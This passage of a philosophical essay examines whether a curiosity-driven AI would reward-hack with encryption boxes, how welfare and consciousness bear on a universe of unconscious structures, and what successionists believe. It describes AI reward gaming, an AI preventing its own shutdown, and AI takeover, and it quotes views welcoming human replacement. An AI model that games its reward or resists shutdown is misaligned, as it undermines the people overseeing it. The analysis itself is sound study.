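No scientific discovery could do much better than these boxes. If an observer can always store its data as they arrive, it can never save more bits than it has taken in. The first box gives the AI 99.77% of this maximum, and each later box gives it 99.97%. Data from nature would give it less, because much of what a telescope records is noise that can't be compressed, and much of the rest is familiar enough to take up few bits from the start. An AI that wanted the largest possible reward should therefore take in data as fast as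 it could and get nearly all of it from boxes. It wouldn't run out of keys, since there are about 10^77 of them.

Such an AI would fill the universe with random-number generators, memory and sensors. No two generators would ever produce the same output, so in one sense everything would always be new. But they would differ only as cubes with different serial numbers do, and few people who hope for an intricate future have this in mind. Schmidhuber might reply that at least one conscious mind, the AI itself, would be there to watch. He regards consciousness as a by-product of compression, because an agent appears in all its own data and a good compressor will have a symbol for it. Even if he is right, a single mind reading the output of random-number generators is a poor substitute for artists and scientists.

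An AI like this might never conquer the universe, because it would discover the boxes early and lose interest in everything else. That seems quite likely if the AI is short-sighted, and it would be lucky for us. But an AI that planned ahead would first gather more matter and energy to make more boxes, and prevent anyone from switching it off.

### What the key is worth

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), Moshe Looks describes a very similar example, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A generator turns a random seed of n bits into 2^n bits that look random. An agent stores all 2^n bits, then reads the seed and replaces them with the seed and a short program for the generator. With a 20-bit seed, about a million stored bits shrink to 20 plus the length of the program. The agent can make the saving as large as it likes by choosing a larger n.

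Looks points out that this doesn't work if the agent measures a description only by the length of the program, ignoring how long it takes to run, and can consider every possible program. Before the box displays the key, such an agent can already write a program that tries every key until one reproduces the first 300 bits of the data, then uses that key to produce the rest. This program might be 2,400 bits long, so learning the key saves only about 100 bits.

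No real machine could finish running the program, because it might have to try 2^256 keys. Schmidhuber sometimes uses a measure that adds one bit to a description each time its running time doubles. By that measure, the search adds about 256 bits, so the key is worth a few hundred bits instead of nearly a million. Looks puts the key's value even lower, and calculates that it would grow only with the logarithm of n.

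However, both defences require the agent to give itself credit for programs it could never run. Schmidhuber's theory is about observers with limited computing power, and Looks notes that the box rewards exactly those observers. So although some ideal agents would find the box dull, any AI that someone might build to follow the theory would have a reason to like it.

Looks proposes weighting the data. Compressing the output of a random-number generator would earn no reward, while compressing books or pictures of human faces would earn some. He thinks people already do this, and that we find even music and mathematics worth understanding only because they are rooted in experiences we care about. He admits that weighted compression progress is less elegant than the original. Somebody also has to choose the weights, most obviously by asking what people find worth knowing.

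### Attempts to repair the reward

Looks also discusses how people discount future rewards. Discounting makes the boxes more attractive to an AI, because a box can display its key as soon as the data have arrived, whereas a new theory of physics may take decades. An agent that discounts exponentially multiplies a reward by the same factor for each day of waiting. If the factor is 0.99, a discovery a year away has to be about 39 times as large as one available now to be equally attractive.

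People seem to discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward by 1 + t if it is t days away. Offered 10 units in ten days or 15 in eleven, they prefer the 15, since 15/12 is more than 10/11. But when the tenth day comes, they switch to the 10 units, because 15 units a day later are worth only 15/2 = 7.5. Looks suggests that this is why people like experiences whose pace they can't control, such as a detective novel that hides the murderer until the end, because these stop them from using up the pleasure too fast. This may well be true of people, but a box could also release its key slowly.

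A more promising fix is to reward only knowledge that the AI can use again. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a quantity that might help: epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever still looks random to it. A model may be able to reuse such structure on quite different tasks. If the AI earned reward only for learning structure, it would get at most about 2,300 bits from the first box and almost nothing from later ones.

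But the AI could respond by changing the rules of the boxes instead of the keys. It could invent languages that nobody speaks, or toy universes with their own physics, each containing a few thousand bits of structure to learn. This universe would be far more interesting to visit, and some of it might resemble mathematics. Still, the AI would have no reason to prefer chess to the tax code of an imaginary country, because epiplexity doesn't measure whether a structure matters for any particular purpose. We could require the AI's knowledge to be useful outside its own constructions, but then we would have to decide which uses count.

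Another approach would require each discovery to connect things the AI already knows. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, note that a new object may look random to an observer or contain a pattern of its own, but they are most interested in objects that let the observer shorten its description of what it had already stored. Einstein's equations did this for astronomers' old records of the planets. Unfortunately, the key also does this, because it turns a million stored bits of apparent noise into a million zeros.

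Herrmann and Schmidhuber's main result offers no protection either. A curious machine has to guess where it will make progress before it spends effort on learning. They prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. This could help the machine decide when to leave a dead end, but a supply of boxes that kept producing breakthroughs would look to it like the most promising field of research in the universe.

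### An agent that wants only knowledge

The boxes would probably not fool an agent that defines knowledge differently. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes such an agent, whose only goal is to gather as much information as possible about an unknown world. It begins with a probability for every computable hypothesis about how its world works, including hypotheses that involve chance. The agent values an observation by how much it changes those probabilities.

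Suppose the agent thinks that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. If it sees tails, it learns that the coin is fair and gains one bit of information. It would gain nothing from flipping the coin a million more times, because each result is uncertain but can't change its opinion of the coin. Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent doesn't count noise as information, avoids traps it couldn't escape, and learns to predict what would happen if it took actions that it never takes.

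The paper doesn't discuss encryption boxes, but the agent would presumably find them dull. It has unlimited computing power, so it could work out the key from the box's first few hundred bits. A randomly generated key would be no more interesting than a series of coin flips.

However, nobody can build this agent exactly as defined, because no machine can calculate all those probabilities. Its curiosity would also end. The total information it can expect to gain depends on how unlikely the truth seemed at the start, and its starting probabilities favour hypotheses with short descriptions. If the laws of its world are simple, it might need only a few thousand bits to learn them, and after that it would have no preference between a galaxy of civilisations and a galaxy of cubes.

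### Curiosity as a training aid

People who train language models have recently started rewarding curiosity to help the models solve problems. When a model learns by trial and error, usually only its final answer earns a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that this makes good lines of reasoning hard to find, and describes extra rewards for trying unfamiliar ones. The method in *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often the model has reasoned in a similar way before and gives it a bonus if it has rarely done so. The paper reports that this led to more varied reasoning and better results on difficult problems.

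*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers that surprise the model itself. The easiest way to write something surprising is to write nonsense, so the method limits the bonus to a fraction of what the answer earns on the original task. It also reduces the role of curiosity as training goes on. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses curiosity more modestly, to have an agent that operates a phone look up information about an unfamiliar app when it is unsure about it.

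All of these systems use curiosity to help with some other task, so they don't test what a model would do if it were rewarded only for curiosity. But the limit in *CDE* is a small piece of evidence for the pessimists, because its designers expected even a modest reward for surprise to cause problems without it.

### Would a curious AI keep us?

When Elon Musk launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023, he said he wanted its AI to be maximally curious. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would preserve humanity because people are interesting.

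This idea has some merit, because a curious AI has a good reason not to destroy things it hasn't studied yet, much as a historian wouldn't burn an archive. As far as anybody knows, humanity is the most complicated thing within several light years, and it keeps producing new things to study. Musk's curious AI might let us live a little longer than an AI that wanted titanium cubes.

The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), arguing that an AI could study people without leaving their society intact, and that it might move on to other experiments once it had learned enough about happy people. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argued in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, free people are not a particularly efficient means of producing truths.

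Schmidhuber's own figures give some idea of the inefficiency. He estimates that a human brain could store 100,000 bits per second over a life of three billion seconds, or 3 × 10^14 bits. At that rate, records of everything eight billion people see and hear in their lives would contain 2.4 × 10^24 bits. The same number of encrypted zeros could be stored in 48 grams of carbon at one atom per bit, or in 48 tonnes, about the weight of a large lorry, at a million atoms per bit. An AI could learn more about people than their own senses record, so these figures aren't an upper limit on what it could learn from humanity. But an AI rewarded for each bit could get the same reward from very little matter, and then reuse it.

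The things that make people interesting may also be bad for them. A historian may find the Thirty Years' War more interesting than decades of peace in a prosperous village. An AI that kept us because we were interesting would have a motive to keep us interesting, and it might not care whether we enjoyed our lives.

"Maximally curious" also doesn't specify what the AI should be curious about. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts people who want the truth because it is useful with a child who loves dinosaurs. The child is curious for curiosity's sake, but not about everything, and she may have no interest in how drains work. Musk's argument works only if the AI is interested in people the way she is interested in dinosaurs, and greater curiosity in general doesn't provide that interest.

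### Borrowed taste

Some researchers who want machines to keep learning forever have tried to give them a human sense of what is interesting. Their field, open-endedness, aims to build systems that keep producing things that are both new and learnable. A machine rewarded only for learning can get stuck on endless trivial variations, such as stacking two blocks, then stacking them slightly further to the left. OMNI, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to judge which tasks would be interesting. The idea is that language models have absorbed human judgements about what is worth doing from human writing. Faldor and colleagues continued this approach in 2024.

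Herrmann and Schmidhuber agree that OMNI works in practice but doubt it will work well enough. A machine may learn nothing from something that teaches a person, because the two learn differently and know different things. A language model also has no special insight into what it is itself about to learn. They think a fully independent learner will need to recognise progress in fields where human intuition is no guide, although they accept that all intelligent beings may one day share a view of what is interesting.

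These criticisms are reasonable if the aim is to build a machine that learns as much as possible. But anyone who wants the machine's creations to be worth having should value the human judgement that Herrmann and Schmidhuber hope to eventually do without. A human judge would reject the millionth encryption box, even though it still offers plenty of learning progress.

However, a language model's borrowed taste may become unreliable when a superintelligence optimizes for its approval. The superintelligence could search for whatever the model rates most interesting, and it might find a kind of gibberish that no human would read to the end. The model would then need a better grasp of human taste, including why the gibberish would disappoint us.

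The games that Burda and colleagues used also reflect their designers' taste. Curious agents learned to play them well, and the researchers suggest this is because designers arrange games to lead players from one new thing to the next. The agents couldn't tell what was worth discovering, but the designers had already put worthwhile things in their path. An AI that had taken over the universe would be arranging its own surroundings, without a human designer to do this for it.

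Curiosity may not need to contain human-like preferences to be worthwhile, as long as other desires limit it. People build puzzles much like encryption boxes, such as crosswords. We like them in moderation because we also want to talk to our friends and find out how the world works, and because we'd be ashamed to spend a whole life on them. Without those other desires, our own love of puzzles might lead somewhere just as bleak.

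But the boxes show only that a desire for compression needs some further preference about which patterns are worth finding, and that preference needn't be ours. An alien species might care about the patterns in magnetic fields as much as we care about faces, and find encrypted zeros just as dull as we do. Its libraries would probably bore most of us, but that wouldn't make them worthless. It's hard to count on a misaligned AI to develop such a preference, though, because a simple reward for novelty doesn't include one and boxes are far easier to make than libraries.

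## Does an intricate universe need conscious minds to have value?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a future with highly complex structures, some far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no being that is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. He calls this "A Disneyland with no children" in a passage that Slate Star Codex Abridged quotes. It differs from a universe where an alien species builds libraries about magnetic fields, because that species would at least be there to read them.

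Such a future could come about without anyone wanting it. The same essay points out that love, family, art and hobbies are not the most economically productive things we could do, and attributes to Bostrom the worry that consciousness may not be either. If an economy run by unconscious machines starts out the same size as one run by conscious beings but grows 1% faster each year, it will be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand years.

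Bostrom's image is disturbing because we tend to think that something can make the universe better only by being good for someone. In a story from his later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the world's richest man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. The heater has no preferences, so the trustees don't know how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. They eventually attach an AI to it so that there will be somebody to benefit.

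Richness theorists such as Mikkelson would reject this principle, because they think a well-organised object has value even if it does nobody any good. But most people rely on something like this principle in everyday life. We wouldn't call a well-equipped hospital a success if no patient ever came.

Bostrom describes a society that lacks both conscious beings and beings whose welfare matters, but he doesn't say that these must be the same beings. If an unconscious machine could be well or badly off, a society of such machines might contain beings whose welfare matters.

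### Four universes

To find out whether the rides or the children matter, we can vary complexity and consciousness separately.

| | Nobody is conscious | The inhabitants are conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonous | Identical titanium cubes | Copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure |
| Varied | Soares's puppet shows | Varied conscious lives |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* describes three main theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what you want. Objective-list theorists think that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement make a life better, apparently even for someone who has no interest in them.

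These theories are about lives, so we need further assumptions to rank the four universes. If a universe is as good as the total wellbeing in it, and only conscious beings have wellbeing, then the cubes and the puppets are both worth nothing on all three theories, and the puppets' intricacy makes no difference.

A hedonist should probably prefer tiny brains to varied lives. Suppose a varied life is as pleasant as the life of a tiny brain but needs a million times as much matter. A galaxy of tiny brains would then contain a million times as much pleasure as a galaxy of varied lives. To make up the difference, variety would have to make each life a million times more pleasant.

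For a desire theorist, the comparison depends on whether the tiny brains want anything. If they don't, their pleasure is worth nothing and the varied lives are clearly worth more. But some philosophers think an experience is pleasant only if the person having it wants it to continue. In that case, each tiny brain has one desire, which is satisfied, and a vast number of these brains might outweigh people who satisfy only some of their thousands of desires.

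Objective-list theorists can most easily explain why the tiny brains, which have no knowledge, friends or achievements, are a disappointment. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that it is hard to say how much each item on a list should count. If pleasure is on the list and we add everything up, a universe with enough tiny brains could still rank highest.

| Theory | Likely ranking | When complexity matters |
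|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Tiny brains, then varied lives, then cubes and puppets | When it gives somebody pleasure |
| Desire theories | Varied lives or tiny brains first, depending on what the brains want; cubes and puppets last | When somebody wants it |
| Objective-list theories | Varied lives first, unless the tiny brains' pleasure outweighs the other goods; cubes and puppets last | When it is part of something on the list, such as knowledge or art |

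### A planet of duplicates

We can't learn much about variety from the tiny brains, because they couldn't live full lives even if they were all different. It would be better to compare a varied population of people like us with a population of copies. A reader commenting on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, discusses two such worlds, a diverse one called "Variety" and one called "Monoculture", where everyone is an exact duplicate of the best-off person in Variety.

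The reader points out that this person's friends don't exist in Monoculture, so all the duplicates are wrong about their relationships. A desire theorist or an objective-list theorist would say this makes them much worse off than the people in Variety. We could change the example so that the duplicates know the truth, but then they would never meet anyone different from themselves and would probably be less happy.

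This is a good reason to want variety within a community, but it doesn't show that communities need to differ from one another. An AI could copy the whole of Variety, friends included, onto a billion planets. The friendships would be real, and nobody would be more bored than before. Whether the extra planets add any value then depends on whether two identical experiences count as two or as one.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in the same state, down to the last atom. He argues that each brain has its own experience, a view he calls Duplication, and rejects Unification, the view that there is only one experience and the second brain is redundant.

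Suppose somebody is deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so concern about pain would be no reason not to make it. Bostrom adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case random processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that every possible pain already exists, so nobody can cause more.

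It would also make our own consciousness depend on what happens in distant galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, takes the opposite side. He imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious side by side while your bodies exchange parts, one bit at a time. No single exchange seems to make you change places, but by the end you seem to have changed places. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that there are two brains and two streams of experience throughout, whether we say the brains swapped places or swapped their matter.

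Bostrom thinks there can be a fraction of an experience. If we split every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthwise, it is still one computer when there is no insulation between the halves, and two when the insulation is perfect. If the insulation leaks at random, the quantity of experience may be in between. Similarly, a computer made of unreliable parts that happened to run perfectly might produce 0.85 of a mind. Its pain would feel exactly as bad as a whole mind's, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. An AI therefore couldn't double the happiness in its universe just by doubling the wiring in each brain, unless the two halves could work independently.

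### What a copy is worth

Even if a duplicate has its own experience, that experience might be worth less than the original. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online discussion, compares two gambles with copies of a person. One guarantees that some copy will survive, while the other gives a 1% chance that any will. One participant asks whether people who prefer the guarantee partly believe in Unification, or whether they think two identical streams of experience aren't worth twice as much as one.

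Suppose each further copy is worth half as much as the one before. The total value of any number of copies is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … < 2

If we discounted exact copies of a mind, a billion galaxies of identical happy brains would be worth less than two happy brains that differed only trivially. An AI could avoid the discount by making each brain's pleasure last for a slightly different time. To prevent this, we would have to discount near-copies as well, and somebody would have to decide which differences between minds matter.

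Pain is a more serious problem for this view. Few people would say that the hundredth identical torture victim hardly matters because there are already 99 others. Anyone who discounts duplicate pleasures but not duplicate pains has to explain the difference. They could instead count variety as a separate good and value each duplicate pleasure in full. This seems more plausible to me than the halving rule, but accepting it means giving up the conclusion that a universe of happy copies is almost worthless.

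### Interesting lives

Variety may matter more within a life than between lives. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem, and asks whether very long lives there would become dull. He treats interestingness and enjoyment as different values. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he suggests that Shakespeare's works might stop being interesting after a few decades of study, but that the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

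If he is right, a repetitive life can still contain a great deal of value, though not every kind. The tiny brains' simple, unending pleasure could therefore be worth a lot, but their lives would lack whatever kind of value Shakespeare provides.

Bostrom is unsure whether somebody who lived for a billion years would run out of possible art. If they did, he suggests, they could slightly change what they find interesting and learn to notice finer differences. They would then be rather like Yudkowsky's aliens, who are happy to replay a video game in new colours. Bostrom can accept this more easily than Yudkowsky because he wants a worthwhile way to spend the time and doesn't require the art itself to be interesting.

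He also argues that a civilisation with nothing left to discover needn't be tedious. Life there could resemble a "living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing while its rules stay the same. The puppet galaxies fit this description, except that nobody lives in them.

Bostrom doesn't think variety justifies every harm, though. *Book review*, another discussion of *Deep Utopia*, quotes a footnote in which visiting aliens insist on preserving humanity's psychopathic killers and death squads because they think it would be a tragedy to replace such rich diversity with a "monoculture" of healthy, happy and peaceful people. Bostrom calls this attitude appallingly callous. A commenter on the review partly disagrees, saying that replacing human civilisation with that monoculture does sound very bad, although far from the worst thing that could happen.

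The essay *God Mode is Boring* argues that happiness and interestingness both matter. It compares the Pod, where 100,000 monks meditate in permanent bliss and nothing ever happens, with Galactic Westeros, where trillions of people live among wars, intrigues, great art and slavery, and the average life is only slightly better than nothing. The essay claims that most people would rather Galactic Westeros existed, even if they wouldn't choose to live there.

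That last qualification weakens the argument. If the variety made life in Galactic Westeros better, it should be a reason to live there. People who want it to exist, but only for others, may be judging it as they would judge a novel. The essay acknowledges something like this when it calls interestingness "a luxury good" and says that a person in a torture chamber wants to be bored. The slaves of Galactic Westeros would presumably prefer the Pod for the same reason.

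### How likely is it that anyone would be there?

If a superintelligence were certain to fill its universe with conscious beings, the puppet galaxies would be only a thought experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance that it would care about consciousness well below one half, and they explain their doubts on the If Anyone Builds It website.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, as an example of efficient thinking without consciousness. It chose moves by estimating how likely they were to lead to a win, and it wouldn't have played any better if engineers had made it feel pleasure and pain. In animals, pleasure and pain signal whether to repeat an action or avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares think these signals belong to an old learning system, and that deliberation came later, on top of it. Someone designing an efficient mind from scratch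 would have no reason to copy this arrangement.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the history of AI. In the 2000s and 2010s, some enthusiasts insisted that the only realistic way to build an AI was to scan a human brain neuron by neuron and reproduce it in a computer, because the brain was the only kind of thinking machine known to work. Engineers have since found an easier way. They think a better understanding of thinking usually reveals more ways to do it.

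If an AI doesn't need consciousness, consciousness will last only if something wants it. An AI that began without consciousness would probably have no reason to acquire it, and one that began with it might remove it to save resources. But Yudkowsky and Soares think pleasure and consciousness could be fairly simple solutions to problems that many minds face, so they wouldn't be shocked if an AI developed both and wanted more of them. They think the AI is less likely to want conscious experiences to be happy.

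Others expect sophisticated thinking to bring consciousness with it. Veit says in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that, on most leading theories, a being with the complete functional organisation of a human would be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a similar idea with a thought experiment that Bostrom describes. Surgeons replace Joe's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same job. If Joe's consciousness faded as they did so, he might see a tepid pink while sincerely insisting that he saw bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that the silicon brain would be as conscious as the original.

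This argument may fail if minds can be fractional, as Bostrom suggests. The quantity of Joe's experience could then shrink while its quality stayed the same, leaving no change for him to notice. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only machines organised like a human brain. Deep Blue, for example, played chess in a very different way from a human. Nobody knows whether every efficient way of thinking shares whatever makes human brains conscious, so we can't infer that a superintelligence would be conscious.

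According to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), many experts now consider AI welfare a realistic possibility in the near future. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports several independent ways to measure "functional wellbeing" in language models, meaning how far they behave as though things were going well or badly for them. These measures agree more closely in larger models, and the models try to end bad experiences when they can. The Center doesn't claim that the models are conscious.

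If functional wellbeing becomes more coherent as models grow, something like pleasure may come naturally with intelligence. But larger models are also generally better at imitating what they learned from, and these models learned from human writing, which is full of people seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. A superintelligence might also have little use for its most sophisticated thinking once it had worked out what to build. If planning a galaxy of cubes requires a conscious mind but stacking the cubes doesn't, the finished galaxy could have almost as little consciousness in it as Bostrom's Disneyland.

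### Can a machine be well off without feeling anything?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think consciousness may not be necessary for wellbeing. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with written records of observations, plans and goals. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

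Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of desire, this agent really wanted to hold a party, whether or not it felt anything. A desire is whatever leads an agent to act in ways that would bring about a certain result if its beliefs were true. If getting what you want is good for you, a successful party was good for the agent.

Another of their examples is closer to the hopeful picture of a novelty-seeking AI. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, aims to discover as many diverse things as possible. Whenever it learns to make a new item, it stores the instructions and can use them to make more complicated items. Some objective-list theorists think that a good life consists in developing one's own capacities. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that, by this standard, a system like Voyager could come to have significant wellbeing.

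The obvious objection is that nothing seems to be at stake for a machine that feels nothing. *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously* asks what the harm is when such a machine fails to reach its goal, as when a chess engine loses a game.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that we already accept benefits that nobody feels. If someone's dearest wish comes true during a dreamless sleep, many desire theorists would say their life has just got better. The philosopher Eden Lin asks why one unconscious being couldn't be better off than another, if this can be true of two conscious beings who feel exactly the same. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that anything that can have knowledge, satisfied desires or other things that contribute to welfare can have welfare.

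Veit accepts, for the sake of argument, that unconscious machines can have knowledge and desires, but denies that these do the machines any good. Being healthy and being loved are good for us, and a plant can be both, but it doesn't follow that plants have welfare. He thinks knowledge and satisfied desires contribute to welfare only in beings that can feel good or bad.

Both sides appeal to an imaginary "zombie" that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suppose that it has no welfare, then imagine giving it first a single unchanging experience, a plain white visual field, and then a constant mild pleasure unconnected to anything it does. They think neither addition could make its satisfied desires count toward its welfare. So they doubt that a being must be conscious to benefit from having its desires satisfied.

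Veit agrees about the white field, because seeing white feels neither good nor bad. He thinks the constant pleasure creates a being with welfare, but that the zombie's desires don't contribute to that welfare because they have no connection to the pleasure. He expects us to agree that success would be good for an AI that felt motivated by its desires and felt satisfaction when it achieved them. This convincingly explains why the zombie's pleasure seems irrelevant, but it makes the sleeper harder to explain, because she feels no satisfaction either. Veit answers that the desires that matter to a person's welfare are those she has consciously experienced at least once, and that a desire she has never felt would be alien to her.

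### An AI that takes itself apart

Soares's puppet-making AI had itself dismantled long before most of the shows. If Veit is right, this makes no difference to their value, because the AI never had feelings and the shows couldn't have benefited it even while it existed.

If unconscious desires count, the AI did have a welfare, and it wanted the shows. They could still benefit it now only if fulfilling a desire can benefit someone who no longer exists. Some people accept this about the dead, and think a novelist's life goes better if people read her last book after she dies. Even then, the puppet galaxies would benefit only one being, however many theatres they contained.

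The probes that carry on the work could change this. If they record what they want and plan how to get it, as the agents in Smallville do, then on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view they may have welfare too, and the puppet galaxies would contain a large population of beings with welfare. If they only follow fixed instructions, they are more like ordinary machinery. An AI that wanted to put as much matter as possible into puppets would presumably make the probes as simple as it could.

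Veit's view has an odd consequence for an AI that was conscious at first and felt eager to see the shows, but later removed its consciousness to save energy and then dismantled itself. Veit says that someone who thinks welfare requires consciousness can still accept that a desire satisfied after death may contribute to a person's welfare. So the shows might be good for this AI because it once felt a desire for them, but they would be worthless to an AI that built the same galaxies without ever feeling anything.

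None of this makes the puppets worth more than the cubes. An AI that wanted titanium cubes would benefit from them just as much as the puppet-maker benefits from its shows, unless it also matters what an AI wants.

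## Are the goals of alien minds worth fulfilling?

One objection to calling an AI's projects worthless is that we may be dismissing them only because humans wouldn't have pursued them. Titanium cubes and puppet shows look pointless to us, but a football match would look just as pointless to a creature that shared none of our interests.

Some prominent people in AI take this thought much further and hope that machines will replace us. This view is called "successionism", although not everyone who holds it uses the word. They want different things from our successors, and only some would have reason to be pleased with a universe of puppets.

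### Who wants successors?

In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and recommends that we embrace it with courage and pride. In an interview from a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Price calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

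Hardly anyone on the other side thinks DNA is sacred either. Yudkowsky and Soares would be happy with five-eyed successors, as long as those successors cared about one another and had fun.

Sutton's political ideal also fits badly with an AI that seizes everything. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he favours "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. A superintelligence that has killed everyone has nobody left to cooperate with. Christiano says that when he asked Sutton about uploads (human minds copied into computers), Sutton agreed that handing the future to them would be better than handing it to powerful AIs, other things being equal. Christiano's impression is that Sutton opposes efforts to keep control of AI mainly because he expects them to produce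 a society of slaves.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, seems to put more trust in competition. According to a New York Times report quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, he told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. He called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. But a paperclip maximiser that defeated all its rivals would count as the best by this test.

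The economist Robin Hanson thinks the important thing is freedom. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues for letting our artificial descendants decide for themselves what to become as they adapt to unfamiliar worlds. One reader of Soares's parable understood Hanson to expect that any descendants who reach the stars will be doing complex, valuable things. If that is Hanson's view, he needs a reason to think that complex things will also be valuable.

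The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he describes it as faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon often talks about increasing entropy, and readers have struggled to tell whether he thinks entropy is good. In a discussion of *Unpicking Extinction*, one commenter says that e/acc treats entropy the way followers of Ayn Rand treat money, as a strong sign of being on the right track rather than as something good in itself. Another supposes that the movement must mean complexity, since disorder hardly fits its mood. Either way, entropy could be a misleading sign, because a cloud of machines turning stars into cubes would also increase it very quickly.

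Daniel Faggella, a market researcher, organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 on what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. According to Vox's account of his talk there, he thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compares it to a flame that humanity is carrying for now. He suggests that if AI could carry the flame further and have experiences we could never dream of, we should let it.

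These views differ over a future in which highly intelligent machines that feel nothing build ever more elaborate structures across the galaxies. Verdon's stated faith gives him no obvious reason to object. Faggella would have to call it a disaster, because the flame would have gone out. He therefore agrees more with Yudkowsky than with Verdon about what is worth having, and must disagree with Yudkowsky mostly about what AIs are likely to do. A commenter on *The memetics of AI successionism*, part of a debate in October 2025, summarized the worry as "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get".

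Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a large AI company suggested a much weaker standard to Vox's reporter. He said he was "okay" with human extinction because AIs learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Soares's puppets would easily meet this standard because the drives behind their dances came from the AI's training.

### Christiano's defence of the successionists

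One of the best arguments for welcoming strange successors comes from a discussion under Soares's original 2023 post, where Christiano stated it on behalf of people like Sutton and Hanson. Christiano had begun by objecting that Soares's parables gave the impression that an AI would care so little about humans that it would certainly kill them all. He didn't think complete indifference was likely, though he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50% and thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if nobody died.

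His evidence was that humans are slightly kind to weak creatures. He thinks we would collectively spend far more than a millionth of our resources on giving them what they want. Humans are the only very intelligent minds we have seen, so it would be strange to be sure that AIs will be a million times less kind. An AI with many unrelated desires is also more likely to have one that is a little kind.

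Soares replied that an AI could care about the preferences of weak creatures in many ways, most of them bad for us. It might grant people's wishes without checking whether the wishes would ruin them. It also isn't clear whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting it grow up. But he moved a little towards Christiano's view, and thought it more likely than before that an AI would keep humans alive and warp them into something it prefers.

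This dispute matters enormously to people alive today but much less to the value of the universe. If an AI controlled a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, humanity could live very well on a trillionth of its resources, which would be a hundred million stars. The AI could still turn everything else into cubes.

Soares then asked Christiano to explain the successionist view that he had supposedly misunderstood. In Christiano's restatement, humans and AIs probably want different things, and from a human point of view it would be better if humans got their way. But we shouldn't make enormous sacrifices or create a permanent society of slaves to make sure of it. We wouldn't want that if our positions were reversed. We have also benefited from changes in values that our ancestors would sometimes have preferred to prevent.

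The restatement then considers how the paperclip example can weaken our sense that we should respect the AIs we build, because it depicts a sterile outcome, such as one pattern repeated endlessly through space. Christiano says this effect depends on "wildly unrealistic premises", namely that whatever AIs bring about will be sterile and uninteresting. If "paperclip" instead stands for something that is bizarre and meaningless to humans, but comes from the same arbitrary and varied desires that selection can produce in anybody, the example no longer has this effect, and we are back to imagining ourselves in the AI's place. He adds that this argument doesn't require AIs to become generous towards other ways of life, though it is more persuasive if an AI's values are shaped by something similar to what shaped ours.

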